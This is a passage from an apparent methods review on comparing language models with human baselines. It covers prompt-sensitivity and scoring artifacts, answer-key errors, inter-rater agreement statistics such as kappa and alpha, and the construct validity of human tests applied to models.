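Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from the way researchers score the replies. A program that looks for an answer in one fixed form will miss a correct answer in another form. Some researchers use log-likelihood scoring, in which the model writes no reply and a program takes the listed option to which the model gives the highest probability as the model's answer. A new prompt template can then lower the score even when the model would have answered correctly in its own words.

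Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. The templates differed in the wording of the instructions, the labels of the options (such as letters or numbers) and the way of asking for the answer. The researchers scored the replies first with the usual rigid methods and then with another language model, which saw the question, the correct answer and the reply, and judged whether the reply meant the same as the correct answer.

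On ARC-Challenge, a test of school science, the small model Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under log-likelihood scoring. The standard deviation was 28 percentage points, compared with 0.5 points when the judge scored the answers. Using the judge also raised the average rank correlation between templates from 0.30 to 0.92 for the four open-weight models. On a test of competition mathematics, where the usual scoring program already recognised equivalent expressions, the judge made almost no difference (0.96 with either method). This result supports the explanation that the scoring method caused the variation, since a careful program also removes the problem.

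The improvement was smaller on harder material. On GPQA, the rank correlation for the same four models rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. Hua and colleagues also report 0.90 for GPQA, but that figure includes the three commercial models, and models that differ widely in ability are easier to rank consistently.

Human annotators checked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark. The result, right or wrong, was the same with all 12 templates on 73% of the questions overall, 86% on ARC-Challenge and 52% on GPQA. Hua and colleagues' conclusion that templates have minimal impact on correctness is fair for ARC-Challenge, but on GPQA the result changed with the template for nearly half the questions. As with repeated runs, changes in individual answers can cancel out in the total score. Some of the changes may also come from nondeterminism, because the researchers used one reply per template.

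*Brittlebench* is open to the same objection about scoring, since its program accepts only a letter inside a special answer tag. A reply with the right letter outside the tag presumably counts as wrong. Romanou and colleagues avoided this problem in one analysis of Claude Opus 4.5 by leaving out every question for which the program could not extract an answer. Under the three most damaging word-level changes, the model's accuracy still fell from 92.0% to 89.2% without written-out reasoning, and from 93.0% to 90.6% with it.

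The two explanations therefore cover different results. Rigid scoring explains most of the very large swings between templates and answer formats, especially in small models under log-likelihood scoring. It does not explain the smaller losses from damaged question text, which Hua and colleagues did not test. On paraphrases, the two papers' results are mostly consistent, because Claude and most of the open-weight models in *Brittlebench* lost about a point or less when the prompt contained no worked examples. GPT-5's loss of nearly six points on paraphrases and the large losses from quotation marks remain unexplained. Rescoring the replies in both cases with a judge would show how many contained a correct answer in the wrong place.

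Total scores may also vary less than individual answers when questions are paraphrased. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that answers to strictly filtered paraphrases were substantially inconsistent, even when replies were deterministic.

Using a model as judge adds a second prompt whose wording can affect the results. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examines 50 judge prompts that differ in six features, such as how they present the scoring criteria. None of these features consistently made different judge models agree more, so no style of wording is known to be safe. Hua and colleagues replaced their judge with a model from another company and got nearly the same scores, which is reassuring for tasks where the judge only matches a reply to a known answer. The wording of the judge's prompt can matter more when the judge rates the quality of an essay.

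### People given the same changed instructions

Prompt sensitivity would be less of a threat to comparisons between models and people if people were just as sensitive to wording. In *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) cautioned researchers against assuming they know how people respond to instructions without testing it. In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) gave the same changed instructions to people and to five open-weight models.

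The tasks were to rate how offensive a text is and to name the emotion in it. For each task, the researchers used a base version of the instructions and nine changed versions. Under each version, ten people recruited online in the United States labelled each text, and each model labelled it 100 times. No participant saw more than one version of the same task. The researchers measured how far the distribution of labels moved from the base version using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and increases as they become more different.

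The average divergence was 0.32 for people and 0.22 for models, but this doesn't establish that people are more sensitive to wording. The human distributions came from ten answers rather than 100, so they are much rougher. Adding only "or" before the last label in the list gave people a divergence of 0.31 on the offensiveness task, so nearly all of their 0.32 is probably sampling noise. The spread across versions is more informative. Its standard deviation was 0.03 for people and 0.14 for models, because the effect on models depended strongly on which change they got.

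Li and colleagues used a statistical test on the label counts to find changes that shifted people's labels by more than chance. The table shows the offensiveness task.

| Change to the instructions | Average divergence, five models | Divergence, people | Significant effect on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add "or" to the list of labels | 0.06 | 0.31 | No |
| Ask for care | 0.09 | 0.30 | No |
| Typos in the labels | 0.23 | 0.29 | No |
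| Labels in capitals | 0.25 | 0.30 | No |
| Reverse the order of the labels | 0.27 | 0.32 | Yes |
| Define the task and the labels | 0.27 | 0.33 | Yes |
| Labels of different intensity | 0.33 | 0.33 | Yes |
| Ask for a confidence score | 0.35 | 0.33 | Yes |
| Different number of labels | 0.47 | 0.35 | Yes |

The five changes that affected the models most were also the five that had a significant effect on people. On the emotion task, replacing the labels with synonyms had a strong effect on both (0.42 for models and 0.44 for people). This makes sense, since choosing between different words is a slightly different task.

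Li and colleagues conclude that typos and the order of the labels affect models more than people, but their evidence is mixed. On the offensiveness task, capital letters and typos in the labels changed the models' answers without significantly affecting people's. Shuffling the labels had the same result on the emotion task. But reversing the labels significantly changed people's offensiveness ratings, and typos in the labels significantly changed their emotion ratings. The researchers ran 18 such tests, and eight were significant. If no change had any effect, about one would be significant by chance. The models were fairly small and the tasks subjective, so the results may not apply to large commercial models or to questions with right answers.

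These results suggest that studies comparing models with people should give both the same labels, response scale and definitions. If people choose among four labels and the model among six, part of any difference in their answers will come from the labels. Small differences elsewhere in the text are less likely to affect people, though they may still affect the model.

### Whether people and models should get identical instructions

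Some researchers would go further and make the whole text identical. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, proposes testing people and AI systems under the same conditions, including the same instructions, worked examples (if any), response format and tools. The goal is to report what percentage of a human sample a system outperforms, which is hard to interpret if the system had better instructions than the people did.

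Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, followed this rule strictly. They gave 13 models, three doctoral students and 165 crowd workers the same codebooks, which are written rules for sorting texts into categories. The students, who were the researchers themselves, did not discuss difficult cases with one another, although human coders often do. Discussion would have given them shared interpretations that were not in the codebooks and that the models could not have had.

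Schneider and colleagues argue that giving humans and models the same task description will often be unfair to one of them. A human expert already knows the field and their own role in it, whereas a model has broad knowledge from training but has to get the particular situation from the prompt. In the hypothetical study of rental contracts, the lawyer knows which country's tenancy law applies without being told. A model with the same instructions might apply another country's law and lose points because the instructions left out a fact that the humans took for granted. One of the papers on which Schneider and colleagues tried their plan accordingly gave the models engineered prompts and the human annotators a comprehensive guideline.

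Giving people and a model the same text can also favour the model. Nakamura and colleagues based the template for their codebooks on research into writing prompts for language models. The template assigns a role and asks for step-by-step reasoning, and they used GPT-5.5 to help fill in the details. People might have done better with a shorter text, or with a few examples and a chance to ask questions. The researchers found the same main results when they repeated their analysis with the original codebooks of three published studies, so this is less of a worry in their case.

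Much of the disagreement goes away if "the same instructions" means the same information. People and models need the same definitions, examples, possible answers and explanation of the scoring. The lawyer and the model should both be told which country's law applies, even if the lawyer doesn't need to be told. The rest of the wording can differ. Step-by-step reasoning is a harder case, because asking for it adds no information but may change how well either performs.

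The choice of instructions also depends on the purpose of the study. A study of whether a model can do the job with the instructions that staff now receive should use those instructions. If an employer is choosing between staff and a model, each should have the instructions that suit them best, because that is how they would work in practice. Researchers can also try both kinds of prompt, as Groen and colleagues did. The dispute over fairness doesn't affect the conclusion if both prompts lead to the same verdict, but researchers should report both verdicts if they differ.

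### Tuning the prompt on the test items

A prompt written specially for the model raises a further problem if the researchers revise it after seeing which test questions the model got wrong, then run the same questions again. The human participants get only one set of instructions and one attempt.

Part of the resulting gain is luck. Suppose researchers write ten prompts for Miller's true/false test, the model's true average is 50% with every prompt, and they run the model once with each on 100 questions. Luck gives each score a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1/600}$, or 4.1 percentage points. The best of ten such scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the true value, so researchers who report the best score would report about 56% on average. With 1,000 questions, they would report about 52%. The gain from luck is therefore largest in small tests, which studies with human participants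 usually use.

Tuning the prompt can also give the model information from the answer key. In Cunha and Macedo's study, GPT-5 and some of the students misread "colleagues". If the researchers had then explained the word in the prompt and tested the same rule again, GPT-5's score would probably have risen, but those students would have had no such help. The explanation may well be one that everybody should have, in which case it belongs in the instructions for both the model and the students before either takes the test.

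Camuffo and colleagues compare trying prompts until one gives the desired result with p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. Repeated prompting is tempting because another run costs little. The bias can favor either the model or the humans, since a researcher who hopes to show that people are better could stop at the first poor prompt.

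Some revision should be allowed, because a careless prompt understates what the model can do. Researchers usually set some items aside for writing and revising the prompt, then freeze it and use the remaining items once for the comparison. Gains from making the task clearer should carry over to the new items, while gains due to luck should mostly disappear. The instructions given to people should be revised too, for example through a pilot study in which researchers find and rewrite the confusing ones.

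A prompt fixed in advance still tests only one wording of the task. Camuffo and colleagues recommend fixing at least three paraphrases and preregistering the rule for combining their results before collecting data. For single-label tasks, they suggest at least 10 runs of each paraphrase, and preferably 20 runs on two different model families. They combine the answers by majority vote, but a study that compares a model with individual people should use the average score across all wordings and runs.

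Three wordings give only a rough idea of how much scores vary with wording. If they are a random sample of the reasonable wordings, a fourth has a 50% chance of scoring outside their range. With 12 wordings, that chance falls to 2 in 13, or about 15%, for the next one. Hua and colleagues found that 12 templates gave nearly the same results on ARC-Challenge as more than 100, so a dozen may be enough for simple tests.

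The wordings should also resemble what users would write. Romanou and colleagues had GPT-4o write their paraphrases, and note that this may have made the questions easier by standardising the language or producing the kind of text that models handle well. A set written by several people who might use the model in their work would avoid this. Where the wordings differ in labels or definitions, researchers can randomly assign participants to them. Li and colleagues did this for ten versions of two tasks, at a total cost of £2,400.

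## Studies of the expert answer key

Repeated runs and different wordings show how much a model's score can vary, but each score comes from comparing the model's replies with an answer key. If the key is wrong on some items, more runs and wordings only give a more precise estimate of an incorrect score.

### How researchers make an answer key

The simplest key is one expert's judgement. In the hypothetical study of rental contracts, a professor of tenancy law might mark all 50 clauses as lawful or unlawful. Everyone else would then be graded against her answers, including her mistakes and her personal views on points that lawyers dispute. Without a second opinion, the researchers could not estimate how many of her answers were mistakes or personal views. A key can also hide doubt when the allowed answers leave no room for it. *Position* (2026), a critique of how machine-learning researchers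 treat such labels, gives the example of a dataset that sorts mushrooms into "edible" and "poisonous". The edibility of some was unknown, and no record survives of which ones.

A panel catches many individual mistakes. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, asked three lexicographers to independently choose the meaning of a word in its sentence, and settled each item by majority vote. A vote can still overrule a minority that is right. Bermejo, Gago and colleagues (2025) instead had expert coders deliberate over news articles about a fiscal programme in Spanish municipalities. In a discussion, a confident member may persuade the rest, and the final key shows one agreed answer even where the coders disagreed widely at first.

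Some keys come from later events, such as a court ruling on a disputed clause. These keys don't depend on the opinions of experts the researchers picked, but they cover only some items. Courts rule on clauses that somebody has challenged, so a key made from rulings would contain too many doubtful clauses. Exam problems often have published solutions, but these may contain misprints or omit other valid answers, and the model may have seen them in training.

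Researchers also build new tests from old ones and copy the errors along with the questions. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traced errors in published keys to this copying, to mechanical labelling rules and to items with no single defensible answer. It used patterns in models' answers to flag suspicious items, and 81% of these were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of unflagged items.

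### Measuring agreement between experts

If several experts answer the same items, researchers can measure how often they agree. The raw percentage flatters them, because two people who guess will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa removes the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which two raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each gave the same number of yeses and noes but assigned them to items at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement.

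Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement, and $D_e$ is the disagreement to expect if someone shuffled all the labels among the items. Alpha works with any number of raters, with missing ratings and with ordered scales, where a near miss counts for less than a large one. For two raters who each give every item a yes or a no, it becomes

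$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{(n-1)\,m}{n_0\,n_1}$$

where $m$ is the number of items on which they differ, $n_0$ and $n_1$ are the total numbers of noes and yeses, and $n$ is the number of labels altogether. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives an example in which two observers judge ten items and agree on six. One says yes twice and the other four times, which makes 6 yeses and 14 noes, so $\alpha = 1 - (19 \times 4)/(14 \times 6) = 0.095$. Kappa is 0.091 for the same data, because chance alone would give 56% agreement.

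Both coefficients can be low when one label is rare, even if raw agreement is high. Suppose two lawyers read the same 100 clauses and agree on 90.

| | Both say unlawful | Both say lawful | They differ | Raw agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlawful clauses are common | 45 | 45 | 10 | 90% | 0.80 |
| Unlawful clauses are rare | 3 | 87 | 10 | 90% | 0.32 |

When unlawful clauses are rare, both lawyers label nearly every clause lawful, and random labelling at the same rates would give about 85% agreement. They agree on only 3 of the 13 clauses that either of them labelled unlawful. Because there are so few such clauses, alpha would rise from 0.32 to 0.42 if one lawyer changed her label on a single disputed clause to unlawful. When unlawful clauses are common, the same change would raise alpha only from 0.80 to 0.82.

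In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), two raters gave the same score to 13 of 14 models, but kappa was exactly zero. This happens when one rater gives every model the same score, because the agreement expected by chance is then also 13 out of 14. Kappa was negative (−0.11) for one set of ratings in *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), although 78.6% of the ratings were identical.

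Statisticians disagree about whether this is a flaw, as *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) explains. Gwet objects that the usual estimate of chance agreement assumes raters make every rating at random. Kraemer and colleagues reply that any measurement is unreliable in a group whose members are nearly all alike. Gwet's own coefficient, AC1, stays high when a label is rare, but *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) warns that it can be positive even for raters who label independently at random. If each lawyer marked a random 8% of clauses as unlawful, AC1 would be about 0.83. A low alpha is therefore a fair warning when the rare label is the one that matters. *Multi-Label Agreement* also recommends reporting agreement for each label, which is 38% for "unlawful" and 95% for "lawful" in the example with rare unlawful clauses.

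These coefficients measure consistency, and consistent experts can still be wrong. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025), which checks judges' answers for logical contradictions, acknowledges that such checks give no warning when all the experts share a mistaken key.

### What a faulty key does to the scores

Suppose all the questions are yes/no, a participant's true accuracy is $a$, and the key is wrong on a share $e$ of the questions. The participant scores a point by being right where the key is right, or by being wrong where the key is wrong. If the participant's errors are independent of the key's, the observed score is

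$$s = a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

If the answer key is wrong on 10% of the questions, a model with a true accuracy of 95% scores 86%, and experts with a true accuracy of 85% score 78%. The gap shrinks from ten points to eight, and a perfect participant would score 90%. But the model still ranks above the experts as long as the key is right on more than half the questions.

Researchers sometimes assume that all errors in the answer key are harmless. *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (2026) argues that systematic errors in its reference answers affect all models equally and therefore do not distort rankings. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested the effect of random errors by flipping labels in 1,000 simulations. Its model rankings hardly changed (average rank correlations were 0.93 to 0.98), but the paper notes that this does not rule out systematic bias.

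When experts wrote the key, it is doubtful that its errors are independent of those made by the experts who take the test, because the two groups have probably had similar training and may make the same mistakes. In the following example, the key has errors on ten of 100 questions. The experts repeat all ten errors, and the model's errors are all on other questions.

| Number of questions | Key | Experts | Model | Who gets the point |
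|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | Right | Right | Right | Both |
| 5 | Right | Wrong | Right | Model |
| 5 | Right | Right | Wrong | Experts |
| 10 | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Experts |

The experts answer 85 questions correctly and score 95%. The model answers 95 correctly and scores 85%. The key has reversed the order.

A reversal doesn't require such an extreme case. If $c$ is the share of questions on which the participant and the key are both wrong, the score is

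$$s = a - e + 2c$$

The model's true lead of ten points therefore disappears if the experts share five more errors per 100 questions with the key than the model does. The bias can also favour the model. A model that learned from texts by the same school of experts may repeat their mistakes, and its wrong answers would be scored as correct if the key contains the same mistakes.

Errors in the answer key account for a larger share of lost points as participants improve. If 10% of the key's answers are wrong and the model's errors are independent of the key's, a model that is 70% accurate loses 34 points, 7 of them because of key errors, while a model that is 95% accurate loses 14, 9.5 of them because of key errors. In tests of image recognition, *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found that 31% to 37% of the apparent errors by the five most accurate models were on images that its judges called mislabelled.

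In the word-meaning test that Philippov and colleagues corrected, the lexicographers' votes changed 211 labels and removed 56 unanswerable items. The corrected key may still contain errors, because the lexicographers reviewed only the items that a panel of models flagged. If the models made the same error as the key, they would not have flagged that item. Meconi and colleagues had earlier compared GPT-4o with a human expert on 400 items from the uncorrected test. GPT-4o scored 82.5 and the expert scored 91.25, but both scores could change under the corrected key.

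### Fourteen tasks without a correct key

Nakamura and colleagues gave people and models the same codebooks and tested whether models agree with people as well as people agree with one another, without assuming that anyone's labels were correct. They took 13 studies from three leading political science journals and added a fourteenth, on speeches that present climate change as a security threat, as an especially hard case. From each study they took one yes/no classification and 100 random texts. Three doctoral students and 13 models, ranging from Mistral 7B (2024) to GPT-5.5 (2026), labelled all 1,400 texts.

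Agreement among the students varied enormously, as five of the tasks illustrate.

| What the coders looked for | Raw agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Negative campaigning | 98.7% | 0.87 |
| Fiscal policy | 88.0% | 0.73 |
| Commercial issues | 90.0% | 0.37 |
| An adversary's domestic politics | 64.0% | 0.27 |
| Emotive rhetoric | 53.3% | −0.02 |

The commercial issues task has higher raw agreement than the fiscal policy task but half the alpha, because few of its texts concern commercial issues. The students agreed on emotive rhetoric no more than chance would predict, so an answer key written by any one of them would have been nearly useless.

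On the seven tasks with the highest agreement, alpha averaged 0.61 among the students. It ranged from 0.47 to 0.64 between the students and 12 of the models, and was lower for Mistral 7B. On the other seven tasks, alpha averaged 0.28 among the students and ranged from 0.29 to 0.44 between the students and the same 12 models. These models therefore agreed with the students about as well as the students agreed with one another, though on the harder tasks the students' own agreement was low.

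The researchers then set aside one student at a time and checked whether the other two agreed. On the seven more reliable tasks, models agreed with the student set aside on 89% of texts when the other two agreed, and on 66% when they differed. On the less reliable tasks, the figures were 81% and 65%. Rare labels may explain part of the lower agreement, since many texts on which everyone agrees are obvious noes. But the models also disagreed more with one another on the texts that divided the students. On the more reliable tasks, the index of disagreement $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of models that say yes, averaged 0.075 when the students were unanimous and 0.250 when they were not. A value of 0.250 corresponds to a vote of roughly 11 to 2. Most of the models tested with varied prompts were also more sensitive to wording on the texts that divided the students.

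The 165 crowd workers each labelled 20 texts from one task. The models mostly agreed on half of these texts and disagreed on the other half. The crowd workers' alpha with the students averaged 0.20, compared with 0.33 for the models on the same texts. The models were closer to the students than the crowd workers were in 11 of the 14 tasks. The models look better than crowd workers but only equal to doctoral students, so the choice of human baseline would have changed the verdict.

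### A clearer codebook

For the task on an adversary's domestic politics, Nakamura and colleagues wrote a new codebook with clearer definitions, explicit rules on what to include and guidance on mixed cases. Alpha among the students rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and alpha between the students and several recent models reached 0.54 to 0.64. Two small models did worse with the longer instructions.

The students' improvement is weak evidence, because they had already labelled the same texts and their team had written the new rules. The crowd workers provide a better test. Ten of them were randomly assigned to the old codebook and 12 to the new one, and both groups labelled the same 20 texts. Disagreement among the workers, on the same index, was 0.42 with the old codebook and 0.29 with the new one. Their agreement with the students was 60% with the old codebook and 66% with the new one, a difference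 small enough to be due to chance.

The study's main weakness is its human standard. The three students also wrote the paper, so they knew what they hoped to find, and they had no training or trial round. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that a trained team would probably agree more, and that their results do not show how models compare with trained experts.

When students used the original codebooks from two other studies, their agreement (alpha) was 0.51 and 0.55, close to the original coders' 0.45 and 0.56. GPT-5.5 agreed with the original coders about as well as those coders agreed with one another. For two of the main tasks, the researchers also recruited five political scientists with doctorates and relevant expertise to label 20 texts per task. These experts agreed with one another on 93% of the texts on which the models mostly agreed, but on only 60% of the texts that divided the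 models. Lack of expertise therefore doesn't explain all the disagreement, although 40 texts are a small sample. On the divisive texts, however, the experts agreed with crowd workers 66% of the time and with models and students only about 56%.

Models and people can also make different errors even when their rates of agreement are equal. A model that misread all sarcasm but made no other mistakes could agree with people as often, on average, as a person who made a few scattered mistakes. The paper's title calls the two kinds of annotation observationally equivalent, but similar averages can't support a claim that strong.

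### Bounds that need no single true label

Some texts remain ambiguous even with a good codebook. For these, Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range instead of choosing a label. Let $A_i$ be 1 if text $i$ has more than one defensible label and 0 if it has only one, and let $\hat{Y}_i$ be the label that a person or model gave it (1 for yes, 0 for no). The share of yeses among $N$ texts, $\theta$, then lies in the range

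$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(1-A_i)\hat{Y}_i \;\le\; \theta \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\big[(1-A_i)\hat{Y}_i + A_i\big]$$

The lower bound counts every ambiguous text as a no, and the upper bound counts every one as a yes. If 12 of 100 texts are ambiguous and 30 of the other 88 are labeled yes, the range is 30% to 42%. This simple form of the method assumes that the labels on unambiguous texts are correct.

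Reading every text for ambiguity would defeat the purpose of using a model, so researchers read a random sample, use disagreement among models as a rough sign of ambiguity in the rest, and correct for how often that sign was wrong in the sample. Someone still has to judge which texts in the sample are ambiguous, and labeling too many makes the range wider than necessary, while missing some can make it too narrow.

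The researchers applied the method to 4,525 passages on climate change from United Nations speeches. They read 200 and judged 24 to be ambiguous. Two standard analyses gave precise estimates of which kinds of country present climate change as a security threat. The method's bounds were much wider, and different defensible labels for the ambiguous passages could reverse the sign of an estimate.

The same reasoning applies when a model is compared with a person. Suppose a model is right on 80 of 88 clear clauses and a lawyer on 76, and they give different answers on 5 of the 12 ambiguous ones. They give the same answers on the other seven, so those clauses don't affect the difference between their scores. The model's lead is therefore between −1 and 9 points, depending on the key's labels for the five clauses on which they differ.

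### Model error or ambiguity

When a model's answer differs from the key, the model may be wrong, the key may be wrong, or the item may be ambiguous. *Large Language Models* (2024), a guide for economists, treats errors in a model's labels as measurement error. It advises researchers to collect validation data and model the errors, and not to use a language model where they can't. This approach works well if each item has a true label that the validation data record. Nakamura and colleagues reply that some texts have no true label, so correcting towards one coder's answers only adopts that coder's interpretation.

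Their finding that people and models disagree on the same texts could mean that the texts are ambiguous, but it could also mean that they are difficult. A hard sum can divide people and models even though it has one right answer. Cunha and Macedo's students and GPT-5 misread the same rule about professors and their colleagues, so a reading can be wrong even when people and a model share it. The codebook experiment is stronger evidence of ambiguity, because the texts stayed the same and only the rules changed.

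Researchers can separate the explanations by looking only at items on which independent experts agree. *Selective Reception* (2026) did this for claims about medieval Jewish commentaries, where two scholars agreed only weakly on which claims were correct. Where the scholars did agree, Claude Opus 4.6 matched their judgments moderately well and Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly at all, so disagreement between the scholars cannot explain Gemini's mismatches on those claims.

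Researchers can also merge answers that experts can't reliably tell apart. On the hard items in the word-meaning test, agreement among the three lexicographers was only 0.54 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. Philippov and colleagues found that a top model scored significantly below the experts when it had to choose among the dictionary's most finely divided meanings. When they merged similar meanings, both the experts' agreement and the model's accuracy rose, and the model's results were statistically equivalent to the experts' under three of the four ways of merging. Much of the original gap therefore came from distinctions that the experts did not draw consistently.

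A more direct method is to have experts review the items on which the model and the answer key disagree. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), each expert reviewed their disagreements with a model and kept their own answer, switched to the model's or called the difference subjective. Experts switched more often when the topic was further from their own specialty. They could see the model's reasoning where it was available, so some may have switched because it was persuasive, not because they had found a real error. Showing new experts both answers without saying which came from the model would be safer. The review should also include items on which the model and the key agree, because a review of disagreements alone misses errors in the key that raised the model's score.

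### When the experts write the key and take the test

A human baseline is circular if the same experts write the answer key and supply the human scores. If one expert does both, she scores 100% by definition. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (2025) scores models against existing expert labels and deliberately recruits no new people for comparison. Such a study can measure how closely a model matches the experts, but it cannot show that the model is better, because every disagreement with their labels counts as an error.

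The circularity is less obvious when a panel sets the key. Suppose three experts each answer 85% of yes/no questions correctly, with independent errors, and their majority vote becomes the key. The key is then right on 94% of the questions. Each expert scores 87% against it, because each has a vote in it. An equally accurate fourth expert without a vote would score only 81%. A model whose errors were also independent would need a true accuracy of about 92% to match the panel members' 87%.

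The model can have the same advantage. In *EduPanel* (2026), 12 experts and an AI system rated teaching videos, and one researcher set the key after reviewing the experts' ratings, their discussion and the AI's commentary. Anything in the commentary that persuaded this researcher would have raised the AI's score. The study therefore also compared the AI with an average of the ratings the experts made before seeing its output.

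*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) used agreement between experts as the standard instead of a single key. Three experts rated 200 conversations on 21 aspects of empathy and related qualities. The median weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.58 between pairs of experts and 0.60 between Gemini 2.5 Pro and the median of the three experts' ratings. That median is steadier than any one expert's ratings, which could easily explain Gemini's 0.02 lead. When Nakamura and colleagues replaced individual coders with their majority vote, the models' alpha rose by 0.08 on average.

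Researchers can avoid the panel members' advantage by having one group of experts write the key and another take the test. If they have only one group, they can score each expert against a key made from the other experts' answers, and score the model against the same keys. Neither method removes mistakes that the whole profession shares, so the ranking could still reverse, as in the 100-question example.

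Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, gave conditions under which agreement alone can show that a model is more accurate than people when the true answers are unknown. Two annotators with accuracy $a$ agree on at least $a^2$ of the items, provided that one being right doesn't make the other less likely to be right. The average accuracy of a large group of annotators is therefore at most about the square root of their average agreement. For example, if they agree on 81% of the items, their average accuracy is at most about 90%. The model is then compared with a key made by combining the annotators' answers. If the model is more likely to be right than to repeat the key's error on items where the key is wrong, its true accuracy is at least as high as its agreement with the key. In the example, a model that matches the key on more than 90% of the items is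 therefore more accurate than the average annotator.

They applied this to a test with 10,000 pairs of sentences and five annotators per pair. The upper bound for the average annotator was 90.4%, and SemBERT, a language model from 2020, matched the key on 91.9% of pairs. The condition on shared errors is hard to check for this test, because models usually learn from labels by similar annotators and may have learned their mistakes. Xu and colleagues recommend testing the assumptions on a small set of items whose true answers are known from another source.

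## Whether a test measures the same thing in models and people

Suppose the tenancy lawyer and the model in the hypothetical study each mark 45 of the 50 clauses correctly, and the answer key has no errors. The lawyer's score is evidence that she could also advise a tenant or draft a lawful clause, because people who can do one of these things can usually do the others. It is less clear that the model's score is evidence of the same abilities. This is a question of construct validity, or whether a score measures the ability it is meant to measure.

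### A new kind of respondent

In a review article for the *Annual Review of Psychology*, Lin argues that a test validated on people is not automatically valid for a model. Test developers choose items and scoring rules by studying how people answer, and their evidence supports one interpretation of the score for one population. A new kind of respondent can change what the score means, even if the questions stay the same. Under the strict definition of validity that Lin adopts, the respondent must have the attribute being measured, and changes in the attribute must cause changes in the score. A model may agree with the statement "I worry about the future", but nobody has shown that it has any anxiety for the questionnaire to measure.

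Consistent answers don't show that a test measures the same thing in models and people. Lin compares them to the readings of a clinical thermometer in boiling water, which stay at the top of the scale and give little information about the water. He asks for five kinds of evidence that are standard in psychological testing.

| Kind of evidence | What researchers should check | A problem Lin reports in work with models |
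|---|---|---|
| Content | Do the items cover the whole ability? | Some studies use a single moral dilemma to represent all ethical reasoning |
| Response processes | Do respondents reach their answers in the way the test assumes? | Llama-2-70B beat people on a test about social blunders because it was biased towards answering that a character didn't know something |
| Internal structure | Do items that go together in people also go together in models? | Models agree that they are extroverts and also that they are introverts |
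| Relations to other variables | Does the score predict what it should? | A model can score low on extraversion but write very extraverted replies to open questions |
| Consequences | What follows when people act on the score? | Researchers may mistake stereotypes copied from the training text for a model's own attitudes |

Most of these problems come from personality and social psychology, where it is doubtful that a model has the trait at all. A skill such as marking clauses is less mysterious, since a model plainly can or can't do it. But Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, apply the same argument to school and professional exams. They ask for measurement invariance, which they define as

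$$F(X \mid \xi = y,\, g) = F(X \mid \xi = y)$$

Here $X$ is the set of answers, $F$ is their distribution, $\xi$ is the ability and $g$ is the group. Among respondents with the same ability $y$, knowing which are models should not help predict the answers. If it does, a model and a person with equal scores may differ in ability.

### Moral judgements that changed with the labels

Lin opens with a 2024 study in which Takemoto asked models to choose which of two groups should survive when a self-driving car's brakes fail. Like people, the models seemed to prefer saving more lives and saving humans over animals, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that their preferences were almost absolute, while people's were more graded.

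Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated the study with Llama-2-7B-chat and then changed the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". Nearly all of the model's apparent preferences reversed. With the new labels, it almost always chose (B) or gave no valid answer, so the score was measuring a habit of choosing by label or position. The original dilemmas were also unbalanced. Where the groups differed in size, the first option favoured the larger group about 75% of the time, so a model that always picked the second option would seem to prefer saving fewer people.

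This is strong evidence against the moral interpretation for Llama-2-7B-chat, a small model from 2023. The larger Llama-3.1-70B did better when Oh and Demberg balanced the options. Changes that kept the "Case" labels altered 16% of its answers on average, although only 12.6% of its answers were the same under all 16 prompts. Requiring the same answer under every prompt is a harsh standard, because a respondent with no firm view would also waver on many of the dilemmas. When the two groups differed only in species, five of the seven changes altered the choice in 4% to 7% of cases, but reversing the labels altered it in 54%. When the groups differed only in gender, every change altered the choice in at least 60% of cases. The model probably preferred humans to pets and had little or no preference about gender.

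Newer models can also change their answers when a question is presented differently. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen, 2026) collected 129,156 judgements of personal dilemmas from four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 37.9% of the dilemmas, the verdict stayed the same after superficial changes to the text but flipped when the story was told from another point of view. People might also react to who is telling the story, so this is weaker evidence of a faulty measurement than a reversal caused by labels.

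### Performance and competence

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows from linguistics the distinction between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when prompted to use that knowledge. For example, psychologists found that infants stare longer at objects that seem to float without support than at objects resting on a surface. Infants apparently know that things fall, but drop their toys anyway because their motor control is poor.

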